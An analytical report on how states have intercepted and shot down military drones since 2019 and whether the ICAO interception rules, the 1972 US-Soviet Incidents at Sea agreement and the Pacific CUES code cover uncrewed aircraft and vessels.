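In its *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019), Iran's Mission to the United Nations said that the drone had turned off its identification equipment and that Iran had sent "repeated radio warnings" before firing. The American statement did not mention warnings. If the drone was in international airspace, the warnings make no legal difference, because Iran had no right to order it away.

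If the drone was in Iranian airspace, Iran probably had the right to shoot it down, though lawyers disagree about why. In Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force*, the law professors Rebecca Ingber and Adil Haque find general agreement that a state may shoot down an unarmed, uncrewed intruder over its own territory, at least if it gives notice where feasible. Iran justified the shot as self-defence, which under the UN Charter requires an armed attack. Ingber and Haque think this argument is dangerous because a state that treats every stray drone as an armed attack could claim a right to hit back well beyond its own airspace. They prefer to argue that the Charter's ban on the use of force does not apply when a state acts against such a drone inside its own borders.

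President Trump wrote that he had stopped retaliatory strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He called that "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". *Trump says he stopped Iran strike with just 10 minutes to spare* (Margolin, Santucci and Faulders, 2019) cited reports that he had ordered the strike and reversed himself once it was under way. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reported that Trump told NBC he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. American newspapers later reported that US forces had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead.

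Iran also said it had held back, choosing not to shoot at a US Navy P-8 patrol plane that was close to the drone and had 35 people aboard (WOAI, 2019). Both governments had reason to present themselves as restrained, so these statements are weak evidence of what they would have done if people had died. But they suggest that leaders on both sides expected the public to see the loss of an uncrewed aircraft as less serious, an idea researchers have since tested in experiments.

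### Failures of identification

In both of those cases the shooter or harasser knew roughly what it was dealing with, but the crew of the German frigate *Hessen* did not. In late February 2024, the ship had just arrived in the Red Sea to protect shipping from Houthi missiles and drones when it fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 drone and missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the drone had its transponder off and that the crew had first asked nearby allies about it. Evidently no one who could have identified the drone received the question in time.

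This happened in an active conflict, where a ship may have minutes to decide what to do about an unknown drone. In peacetime, the *Hessen* would have had time to keep asking. A crew aboard the aircraft would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the same sea, and its two crew members ejected.

NATO's shootdowns of stray drones in 2026 were deliberate, but they were a by-product of the war in Ukraine, in which both sides launch large numbers of long-range attack drones and jam each other's navigation. On 8 June, radar picked up a drone entering Latvia from Russia. French Rafale fighters from Lithuania identified it, and one shot it down on NATO commanders' orders about 30 km from the border while people on the ground took shelter. D'Urso (2026) reports in *French Rafale Shoots Down Unknown Drone Over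 Latvia* that the Latvian military blamed Russian electronic warfare for sending the drone off course. Nobody could say that day whether it was Russian or Ukrainian.

On 15 September, NATO jets destroyed a drone carrying explosives that had entered Lithuania from Belarus, according to *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace* (Weeks, 2026). Romanian F-16s had shot down a drone over Estonia the month before, and Romania had begun shooting down stray drones over its own territory by the end of July.

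NATO treats crewed intruders differently from uncrewed ones. When three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO jets escorted them out. Escorting works only if someone in the other aircraft can see the escort and change course. A stray attack drone can do neither, and it may explode wherever it comes down, so NATO can only shoot it down or watch it.

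### The air rules

The 1944 Chicago Convention is the basic treaty of civil aviation and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Kosolapov (2015) quotes the relevant articles in *IMPROVE SAFETY for Flights over the High Seas*, a presentation for the airlines' association IATA. Under Article 3, the Convention does not apply to state aircraft, which include all aircraft in military service. A military aircraft over the high seas therefore need not follow air traffic control or switch on a civil transponder. The RQ-4's silence in 2019 was not unlawful in itself, though it made the aircraft look more suspicious.

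In exchange, states promise that their military aircraft will fly with "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". In practice, the military crew takes over the job of staying clear of airliners. American air traffic rules let a crew do this if at least one of four conditions holds:

- the weather is clear enough to see other aircraft
- a radar station on the surface is watching the aircraft and can talk to it
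- the aircraft has its own radar that is good enough to keep it clear
- the aircraft is outside controlled airspace

An uncrewed aircraft far out at sea cannot easily meet the first three.

The duty of due regard in Article 3 protects only civil aircraft, so the Su-27 pilots owed the Reaper nothing under it. Article 3 bis's ban on using weapons against aircraft in flight also covers only civil aircraft. The law of the sea has a broader duty to respect other states' interests when flying over the high seas, but it sets no minimum distance between aircraft. Russia also could not close international airspace to the Reaper by announcing a restricted area, because over the high seas a state can warn other aircraft of danger but cannot forbid them to enter.

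The ICAO interception procedures, in an annex to the Convention, cover how a fighter pilot should approach a civil aircraft and how the civil pilot should respond. The fighter approaches from behind and takes a position on the left, slightly above and ahead, at first no closer than 300 metres. It then uses a small set of visual signals.

| Fighter's signal | Meaning | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
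| Rocks its wings and flashes its lights, then turns slowly onto a new heading | Follow me | Rock wings, flash lights, follow |
| Breaks away in a climbing turn of 90 degrees or more, without crossing the other's path | You may proceed | Rock wings |
| Circles an airfield with its wheels down and landing lights on | Land here | Lower wheels, turn on landing lights, land |

The civil pilot must also try to call the fighter on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and set the transponder to the emergency code unless told otherwise. Military pilots know these signals and use them with each other, but no treaty obliges a military aircraft in international airspace to follow an interceptor.

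### What a remote pilot can see and answer

A Reaper's crew sees through a fixed nose camera, used mainly for take-off and landing, and a pod of cameras under the front of the aircraft that the crew can turn, according to Popular Science's *What to know about the MQ-9 Reaper*. The March 2023 encounter was filmed only because the pod was pointing backwards. These cameras are poorly placed to see a fighter in the ICAO position, above and to the left, because the pod hangs below the fuselage and the nose camera covers only a cone straight ahead. A fighter pilot could rock his wings for some time without the crew seeing it.

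If the crew does see the signal, the remote pilot can easily answer by commanding the aircraft to rock its wings or flash its lights, and a delay of a second or two does no harm. Radio can also work if the aircraft's radio is tuned to the right frequency. But the remote pilot cannot feel the turbulence of a jet passing close by or look over a shoulder to see where it went.

Link delay matters much more in a close pass. A link through a high-orbit satellite adds half a second of delay, and processing the video adds more. The US Air Force long used a separate crew near the runway to handle Reaper takeoffs and landings over a direct radio link, because the delay made it too risky to do them by satellite.

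In the Black Sea video, about seven seconds passed between the start of the last approach and the impact. If the operator took four seconds to notice the jet, decide to turn and get the command to the aircraft, a Reaper banked at 30 degrees would move about 25 metres sideways in the remaining three, not much more than its wingspan. The actual distance would be shorter because the aircraft needs time to roll into the turn, and the fighter could turn too.

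An aircraft flying on its own software has no delay, but it would have to recognize a fighter in a camera image, distinguish wing-rocking from ordinary movement, and interpret spoken orders. Each of these looks feasible with current image and speech recognition. Deciding whether to obey is harder because it depends on who is giving the order and where the aircraft is.

An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its control link can also report this by transmitting transponder code 7400, which a fighter with the right equipment can read. If a military drone flies with its transponder off, its operators would have to program it to switch the transponder on when the link fails. That would help a fighter pilot understand why the drone is flying erratically, but a rival jamming the link would also learn that the jamming had worked.

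### Detect-and-avoid systems

Civil pilots must look out for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, a phrase that for decades had no numerical definition. A detect-and-avoid system does this for an uncrewed aircraft. It finds other aircraft by their transponder signals, or by radar or cameras if they have none, and predicts their paths. It then warns the remote pilot or turns the aircraft by itself.

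Software needs a definition of well clear, and RTCA, an American standards body, published one in 2017. For flight away from airports, two aircraft are no longer well clear if three things are true at once:

- They are less than 450 feet apart in height.
- If both keep flying straight, they will pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 km) of each other horizontally.
- They are already within 4,000 feet horizontally, or a measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

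Modified tau is (r² − D²) / (r × v), where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, v is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. At long range it is close to distance divided by closing speed. Subtracting D² makes the alarm go off earlier when the aircraft are near each other but closing so slowly that distance divided by speed would still be large. For a fighter closing at 200 metres a second, the limit is reached at about 7.2 km.

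These numbers work for ordinary traffic, in which the other pilot is either trying to avoid a collision or has not noticed the drone. A fighter pilot making an interception is trying to get close. ICAO tells the pilot to begin at 300 metres, already far inside the 4,000-foot limit, and the fighter will stay inside that limit for as long as it flies alongside. A detect-and-avoid system would treat a correctly flown interception as a continuous emergency and keep calling for a turn away while the fighter is signalling the drone to follow.

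ICAO noticed the same problem with the collision-warning systems on airliners. It warns that an airliner might swerve in response to an alarm and that the fighter pilot might take this as a sign of bad intentions. It therefore advises the fighter pilot to stop transmitting altitude, so that the airliner's system does not issue an instruction to climb or dive. This precaution works only with equipment that relies on transponders, so it does not affect a drone that tracks the fighter by radar or camera.

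Collision-avoidance systems have a more serious weakness against a hostile pilot. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, picks its manoeuvres from tables that its designers computed in advance by treating the other aircraft's future movements as partly random. A pilot who wants to stay close will counter each turn, and a Su-27 is more than twice as fast as a Reaper drone. A rival who had worked out the thresholds that trigger a manoeuvre could also use them to push the drone off its route without flying close to it.

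### What the intercepted aircraft should do

The rules for an intercepted civil uncrewed aircraft are clear. Its remote pilot should do what any other civil pilot must do: follow the fighter, call on 121.5 MHz and tell air traffic control. In practice, the remote pilot may be unable to see the fighter's signals, and the rules on signals do not solve that problem.

Few written rules cover the interception of a military drone. The 1972 INCSEA agreement restricts harassment in the air, but only of crewed aircraft. Shugart argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the way Russian pilots flew near a Reaper drone in March 2023 would have broken the agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. There is no public rule on whether a military drone should answer a wing-rock, whether its operators must listen to the emergency frequency, or what the drone should do if a fighter appears while its link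 is down.

Judging by these incidents, an intercepted drone in international airspace should probably hold its course, height and speed, because a fighter pilot can keep a safe distance from an aircraft that moves predictably. Predictability did not save the Reaper, if it was flying steadily as the American account implies, but a late swerve would have been as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one, and it would have supported Russia's claim of abrupt manoeuvring. Operators should also answer on the emergency frequency, if only to say whose aircraft it is, and keep a camera on the fighter. The Pentagon released its video to show publicly what the Russian pilots had done. Without it, the public would have had only the two governments' conflicting accounts, as is still the case for the RQ-4.

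Switching off detect-and-avoid during an interception removes the false alarms but also leaves the drone unable to detect airliners, the one kind of aircraft it has a clear legal duty to avoid. It would be better for the operator to mark the fighter as a known escort, so that the system ignores it but still reacts to everything else. If the link is down, the operator cannot do this, and the software would have to distinguish an escort from a collision threat by itself.

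The fighter pilot has no better guidance for a military drone that does not answer, and cannot tell whether its operators are refusing, have lost the link, or are watching a different camera feed. For an airliner that does not answer, ICAO's procedures call for the pilot to keep trying other means of contact, and Article 3 bis prohibits shooting at it.

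## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement work, and how well?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) after more than two decades of dangerous encounters between their crewed ships and aircraft. Until about 1960, most of these happened in the air, as American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes across it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012), a US National Defense University study, cites an account that puts American losses at over 200 airmen.

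In the 1960s the Soviet navy began to operate far from home, and the danger shifted to the sea. Soviet ships aimed weapons at American carrier groups, shone searchlights at them and manoeuvred dangerously close as the groups launched aircraft or took on supplies. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called these encounters a "running game of chicken" and conceded that both sides played, as the historian David Winkler recounts in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

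On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with USS *Walker*, which was hunting submarines in the Sea of Japan. Another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968 President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on safety at sea. Moscow ignored the offer until November 1970, when it accepted.

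The negotiation took only two rounds, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. The main dispute was over the Soviet delegation's demand for fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly because they collected intelligence at close range and had fewer chances than the Soviets to look at the other side's ships in port. They also worried about setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations. Moss (2018), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement on 25 May 1972 during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

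### What the agreement requires

INCSEA has ten short articles. Article I defines terms. Article II requires each government to instruct its commanding officers to observe the "letter and spirit" of the international collision regulations, then an earlier version of today's COLREGs. The regulations already applied to warships, so Article II added little to the law, but it gave each navy grounds to complain to the other about a captain's seamanship.

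Article III is the longest and covers the conduct of ships:

- Ships stay well clear of each other, except when the collision regulations require them to hold course and speed.
- They do not hinder the movements of the other side's formations, and formations do not manoeuvre through busy traffic lanes.
- A ship watching another keeps far enough away to avoid a collision and does not "embarrass" it, which in seamanship means to hamper its movements.
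- Ships in sight of each other signal what they are doing with internationally recognised flags, lights and sounds.
- They do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges.
- Ships exercising with submerged submarines show a warning signal.
- Ships keep clear of vessels that are launching or landing aircraft or replenishing at sea.

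Article IV requires aircraft commanders to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects that endanger them. Under Article V, ships must signal before they launch or land aircraft, and aircraft must show navigation lights at night when they can.

Article VI requires each side to broadcast warnings of planned activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile tests. The warnings should normally go out three to five days ahead. It also encourages wider use of signals. The two navies adopted extra codes for this, including IR1 for "I am engaged in oceanographic operations".

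The remaining articles cover how the agreement is run. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent them at embassies (Article VII). The agreement renews automatically every three years, but either side can end it with six months' notice (Article VIII). Delegations meet every year to review how it is working (Article IX). Article X set up a committee to study fixed distances, which the Soviets kept raising at later reviews and the Americans kept refusing.

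The first annual review led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, that extended part of the agreement to merchant ships and other non-military vessels. Each side pledged not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement still did not cover encounters between submerged submarines. The United States insisted on this, although submarines also followed each other closely, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

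### How one navy complained to the other

Most of these rules describe ordinary good seamanship, so a captain could follow them without making political concessions. The bigger change was how the two sides handled complaints. After the *Walker* collisions, the American government had protested to the Soviet embassy while Congress argued about the matter in public. After 1972, a naval officer could take a complaint to another naval officer, and both knew their navies would meet again within a year.

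Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* describes how Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, told its members not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. In 1983, Secretary of the Navy John Lehman told reporters that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. He said the US Navy had in turn changed how its fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, because the Soviets had objected.

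Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes how this worked in 1980, when relations were bad. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December, and Washington was cutting back contacts with Moscow. That spring the US Navy sent USS *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The Americans counted six violations of INCSEA by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, and navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

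The annual review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered putting it off, and a senior colleague asked the Pentagon's civilian leadership to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one. Pentagon officials had also considered postponing the meeting or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against a delay, warning that the Soviets could treat it as a breach and demand a new negotiation. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for this kind of violation.

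The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule and raised the *Harlan County* incidents. It showed its government's displeasure by declining the lavish entertainment outside the capital that earlier reviews had included. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler does not record how they answered the complaint about the *Harlan County*, and the protest through the attaché evidently did not stop the harassment at once. The case is therefore better evidence that the channel survived a political freeze than that it changed Soviet behaviour.

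A protest had a clearer effect in 1983. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy complained under INCSEA. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Soviets stopped after he told them to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything.

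American participants thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly for the prestige it brought, because no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart. If so, Soviet admirals had their own reason to restrain their captains, even when relations between the governments were poor.

### How much did it reduce incidents?

Officials and historians agree that incidents became less common. Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", and Winkler writes that the number fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Neither gives annual figures, so it is hard to say how large the drop was.

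Any such figures would also depend on what captains chose to report. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) said that American forces were underreporting incidents with Russia, although they had to report violations within 15 days. It also said that an encounter rated "safe and professional" could still violate INCSEA. A simulated attack from beyond visual range might not lead to an ordinary report.

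Even good counts would not show that the agreement caused the drop. Incidents fell sharply from late 1968 through 1969 without an agreement, then rose again in 1970. Relations between the two governments were also improving when they signed, and a government that wants fewer incidents will probably both restrain its captains and sign an agreement.

Examples of a specific practice stopping after a complaint about it are more convincing, because they link a change in behaviour to the procedure. They come mainly from American officers and officials who took part in the process and had reason to be proud of it. But these people also dealt with the Soviet navy as an adversary, and Lehman was unlikely to flatter it.

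The best-known collisions after 1972 were deliberate. On 12 February 1988 the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of innocent passage. The Soviet frigate *Bezzavetny* bumped the *Yorktown* to push it out, and a smaller frigate did the same to the *Caron*. The *Yorktown* reported minor damage.

The bumping is weak evidence against INCSEA, because the agreement covers the high seas and this happened inside the Soviet territorial sea. The dispute was also about whether foreign warships could be there without permission, not about seamanship, and the Soviet captains used their hulls to enforce their government's view. Better rules on manoeuvring could not have settled that dispute. The two governments settled it in 1989 with a joint statement that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent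 passage.

The record with Russia worsened after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Moss describes a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft that flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in February 2017, at 300 feet and over 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* adds cases at sea, including a Russian frigate that interfered with an American carrier group's flight operations in 2016. The agreement's text was essentially the same as in the 1980s, and delegations still met in most years.

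### Motive or missing rules?

Redden and Saunders had already argued that an agreement of this kind depends on what the two governments want. They say INCSEA became possible because three conditions coincided around 1970.

Both governments feared that an incident at sea could escalate. A Soviet exercise in 1970 involved more than 200 vessels, and a collision among so many ships could draw in others before leaders had time to react. Surveillance had also become more equal. Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft now worked off the American coasts, where US forces could harass them just as Soviet forces harassed American ones. Finally, détente, an easing of tensions, had already brought the two governments into talks on nuclear arms. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered most but concede that the evidence is too limited to be sure.

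Winkler puts more weight on the Soviet navy's own problems. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown fast and was vulnerable to American harassment. The navy had also given command of new missile ships to officers in their early thirties, and some admirals doubted their judgement and ship-handling. That last point is plausible, but the evidence for it is an American delegate's memory, two decades later, of a remark a Soviet captain made privately at a reception in Leningrad in 1971.

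Redden and Saunders found that none of the three conditions held strongly enough between the United States and China in 2012. They argue that China already had enough rules to follow at sea and sometimes broke them on purpose to make American surveillance in China's EEZ riskier and more expensive. In March 2009, for example, five Chinese vessels harassed the survey ship USNS *Impeccable* 75 miles south of Hainan, and a crewman on a trawler apparently tried to snag its towed sonar with a grappling hook. Unclear collision regulations don't explain such behavior. Redden and Saunders compare China's method to what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side makes an accident more likely so that the other will back off.

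The argument is strong for cases like the *Impeccable* but weaker in the air, where, as Redden and Saunders admit, military pilots can rely only on established practice. It also has little bearing on incidents that neither government intends. If the Soviet admirals really were worried about their young captains, clear rules and a yearly meeting would have helped even without any change in policy. A software fault that turns a USV the wrong way is the same kind of problem.

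The United States rerouted its drones after the 2023 Black Sea collision, which suggests that Schelling's tactic can work even when the target has no crew to endanger.

Redden and Saunders thought China's position might change over 10 to 15 years as its navy became more active and its interests spread. Chinese ships and UAVs now operate regularly near Japan, so surveillance has become somewhat more equal. The recent decline in risky Chinese intercepts is consistent with their theory, but the 2023 meeting between the US and Chinese presidents explains it at least as well.

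### Is the agreement still in force?

Russia inherited INCSEA from the Soviet Union, and the agreement outlasted several bad periods, though Moss notes that the meetings sometimes lapsed for several years. The two navies met in 2016 even though regular contact had stopped over Crimea (Copp, *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*, 2016). They met again in Washington in July 2019 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2019 Statement*, 2019). The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, and the next took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

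Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. Less than two weeks after the invasion, the US Navy issued its order on underreporting and still required commands to collect violations for the next annual consultations. Neither government appears to have given notice to end the agreement. If neither has, it renewed automatically again in May 2026 and remains legally in force. It is less clear whether the navies still hold the consultations, and without them the agreement loses much of what made it useful in 1980 and 1983.

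Other countries copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements between Moscow and twelve NATO members, including the United States. Most date from 1986 to 1991.

### Which uncrewed craft does it leave out?

Article I defines aircraft as "all military manned heavier-than-air and lighter-than-air craft, excluding space craft". The word "manned" excludes every military UAV, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. A Russian fighter pilot therefore breaks no INCSEA rule by simulating an attack on an American UAV, and the UAV's operator breaks none by diving it at a Russian ship.

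The same article defines a ship as either a warship or a naval auxiliary, meaning a support vessel such as a tanker. Its definition of a warship is close to the one in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A warship must be "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline", which on an ordinary reading excludes USVs and UUVs. The US Navy takes the looser view that sailors can man a craft remotely, but Russia would not have to accept that.

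The agreement could also cover some uncrewed vessels as auxiliaries, because its definition of an auxiliary doesn't mention a crew. The definition covers naval ships authorised to fly a naval auxiliary flag, where a country has one. A large USV that carries supplies might qualify, but only if it counts as a ship, and a small glider almost certainly would not qualify.

The 1973 protocol protects "non-military ships" and does not require them to have a crew. A Saildrone that a company owns and operates might therefore have some protection against simulated attacks while an identical one in the navy's inventory has none. The negotiators are very unlikely to have intended this difference, since they were thinking of freighters and fishing boats.

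Some of the rules protect or restrict uncrewed craft indirectly. A Russian ship that cuts through a carrier group to reach a USV sailing with it would still be hindering a formation of crewed ships. The ban on launching objects towards passing ships might apply to a crew that sends a small UAV straight at another ship's bridge. These readings are arguable, but neither covers a lone USV that meets a foreign warship.

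### Which rules would still work?

Widening the definitions would bring uncrewed craft into the agreement, but some of its rules assume that a commander is on the spot.

| Rule | What changes when no one is aboard |
|---|---|
| Advance warning of dangerous activity | Nothing, because a headquarters issues the warning |
| Reports through attachés and annual reviews | Nothing in the procedure; recorded video and position data could settle more disputes |
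| No simulated attacks or searchlights | The ban still makes sense, but it should also cover dazzling a craft's cameras |
| Signals by flag, light and sound | The craft must send them and recognise them, or relay them to an operator |
| Staying well clear and not embarrassing a watched ship | Software needs distances or times in place of a captain's sense of what is safe |
| Caution and prudence in the air | An operator can exercise it only as far as the cameras and data link allow |
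| Instructing commanding officers | The instructions must go to remote operators and to the people who write and approve the software |

For a remotely operated craft, the simplest change would be to treat the operator as its commander. The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, reprinted as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States* (1989), already defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" a ship, aircraft or ground unit and does not require that person to be aboard.

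Autonomous craft revive the debate over whether to set fixed distances. The Americans preferred general wording because it left captains free to judge each situation, but a program has to turn "well clear" into numbers. If each navy chooses its own numbers and keeps them secret, a foreign captain cannot tell whether a USV at 500 yards is harassing the ship or following its settings. Publishing the numbers would remove that doubt but would also show a rival how close it can come before the USV reacts. Moss argues for fixed distances for aircraft even when both sides have crews, because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure.

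The annual review might work better for software than for people. Lehman's examples involved habits that a navy had to train out of many crews. If a foreign navy showed that a USV kept turning across its ships' bows, the owner could correct the fault in every vessel running the same program. But the owner would first have to admit that the manoeuvre was a fault, and perhaps explain something about how the software makes decisions.

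## Do CUES and the US-Chinese rules cover uncrewed craft?

INCSEA's definition of aircraft excludes uncrewed ones. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which Pacific navies adopted four decades later, explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft but does not mention uncrewed vessels on or under the water. The bilateral US-Chinese rules are less clear about all three kinds of craft.

### What the code asks of ships

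The Chinese officer Zhou (2014) writes in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* that New Zealand first proposed such a code in 1994. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of 21 navies including those of the United States, China and Japan, approved the 2014 version in Qingdao, China, on 22 April that year. Zhou calls the vote unanimous, while U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described it as "an overwhelming majority".

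The English text of CUES, reproduced with a Japanese translation in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), states more than once that the code is not legally binding. Navies adopt it voluntarily, and navies outside the forum may use it too. The forum leaves disputes about incidents to the states involved.

The code applies when ships or aircraft of two navies meet "casually or unexpectedly". On a strict reading, this excludes many of the encounters that cause trouble, because a destroyer ordered to shadow another ship does not meet it by chance. The code also does not specify which waters it applies to, a gap that *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* criticises. This is awkward in the South China Sea, where states disagree about whose waters they are in. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* quoted one view that China wanted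 to keep the code separate from territorial questions.

Like INCSEA, CUES sets no minimum distance between ships. Captains should keep a "safe distance", and the code lists what they should consider in choosing it: visibility, traffic, wind and sea, how well both ships manoeuvre, how reliable their engines are, how well trained the crew is, and whether they understand the other ship's intentions. A captain who meets a USV can judge the first few as usual but may know nothing about its intentions, which by the code's reasoning is a good reason to stay further away.

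The code then lists acts that "the prudent commander might generally avoid":

- simulating an attack by aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at a ship or aircraft
- firing signal rockets, weapons or other objects towards it, except in distress
- shining lights into a ship's bridge or an aircraft's cockpit
- using lasers in a way that injures people or damages equipment
- performing aerobatics or simulated attacks near ships

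Most of this resembles INCSEA, but the wording is weaker, because "might generally avoid" leaves a captain free to treat a given encounter as an exception. The laser rule is useful for uncrewed craft because it protects equipment as well as people, so it covers a laser that burns out a USV's camera. The rule against illuminating bridges and cockpits does little for a craft without a bridge or cockpit.

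The code warns that interference with command and control systems may be a safety hazard, a provision that probably matters more for uncrewed craft than its drafters expected. It says a ship that detects interference should find the source, tell that station and ask it to isolate the cause. But the code does not list jamming among the acts to avoid, and a USV whose link is jammed may be unable to alert its operator, let alone contact the other ship.

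### An exchange of signals

Radio is the code's preferred way to communicate. Ships call each other on VHF channel 16, the common calling channel at sea, and speak English unless they agree otherwise. The code provides short groups, such as "TA 89", that each stand for a set phrase, so that officers with little English can understand one another. The word "tack" separates parts of a message that might otherwise run together, and times are in Coordinated Universal Time ("Zulu").

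The table shows a hypothetical exchange based on these rules, in which two frigates meet unexpectedly and the first wants to pass behind the second. The right-hand column lists what would change if the second ship were uncrewed.

| Between two crewed frigates | If the second ship is uncrewed |
|---|---|
| The first frigate does not know the other's call sign, so it calls "unknown station" on channel 16 and gives the contact's position, course and speed. | The craft must relay the call or recognise itself in the description. Software can easily compare the figures with its own position, but picking them out of accented speech on a noisy channel is harder. |
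| The second frigate answers with its radio call sign and nationality, and the two agree on another channel. | A synthetic voice can answer, provided that the owner has given the craft a call sign and is willing to identify it. |
| The first frigate sends its intention as a coded group with a time, and ends with "over". | This step suits software well, because it can look up a fixed code more reliably than it can interpret free speech. |
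| The second frigate replies that it will hold its course and speed. | An operator can promise this. Software can too, but the promise is worthless if its collision-avoidance program then decides to turn. |
| The first frigate turns to starboard and sounds one short blast, as the collision regulations require. | The craft needs microphones to hear the blast, or sensors good enough to notice the turn without it. |
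| If the second frigate's steering fails, it sounds at least six short blasts and hoists two black balls, or shows two red lights at night. | The craft can sound the blasts and switch on the lights automatically. CUES has no separate signal for a craft that can still steer but has lost its operator. |

Delay on the data link does little harm here. For example, when ships are to act together on a coded order, the sender announces "execute to follow", repeats the message and allows time to decode it before giving the order to execute.

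The weak point is that CUES explicitly does not require any exchange of information. It lets a commanding officer decide whether to share position and intentions. A USV that gives its call sign without indicating where it is going therefore follows the code, but the crew that called it still has to guess what it will do.

### Uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles

CUES defines naval aircraft to include helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and "unmanned aerial system or vehicles". It therefore covers a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, and a warship that aims its fire-control radar at one acts against the code. The Triton's operators also have duties, such as following the radio procedures as far as they can. Aircraft normally use aviation procedures instead of the coded groups, and ships call them on 121.5 or 243 MHz.

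The code may not cover the many large UAVs that belong to air forces, because it refers to "naval" aircraft. It specifies which types of aircraft count, but not whether an air force's aircraft can be naval. A US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper is probably not covered, even when it flies over the same sea as a US Navy Triton.

CUES defines a "naval ship" as including warships, naval auxiliaries and submarines. An auxiliary is a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control and that is on non-commercial government service. This definition does not require a crew, so there is a good case that a navy-owned USV is an auxiliary if it counts as a vessel. On that question, CUES defers to the collision regulations where they apply. In *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy accept that some uncrewed craft are ships and must meet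 the existing rules for shipping, which they expect to become harder to meet as autonomy increases. The case is weaker for a USV that a contractor owns and runs, since the navy would have to show exclusive control.

A paragraph on immunity also covers a USV that qualifies. It describes any interference with a naval ship or aircraft as an infringement of the flag state's sovereignty. China endorsed that sentence two and a half years before its sailors took the glider near the *Bowditch*. But the paragraph adds no legal obligation, and China could have replied that a glider is not a vessel.

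UUVs fit the code worst. It counts submarines as naval ships but does not define them, and its only advice on submerged craft is that surface ships exercising with submarines should consider showing a warning signal. It does not say how two submerged craft should keep apart, and neither could receive a radio call on channel 16.

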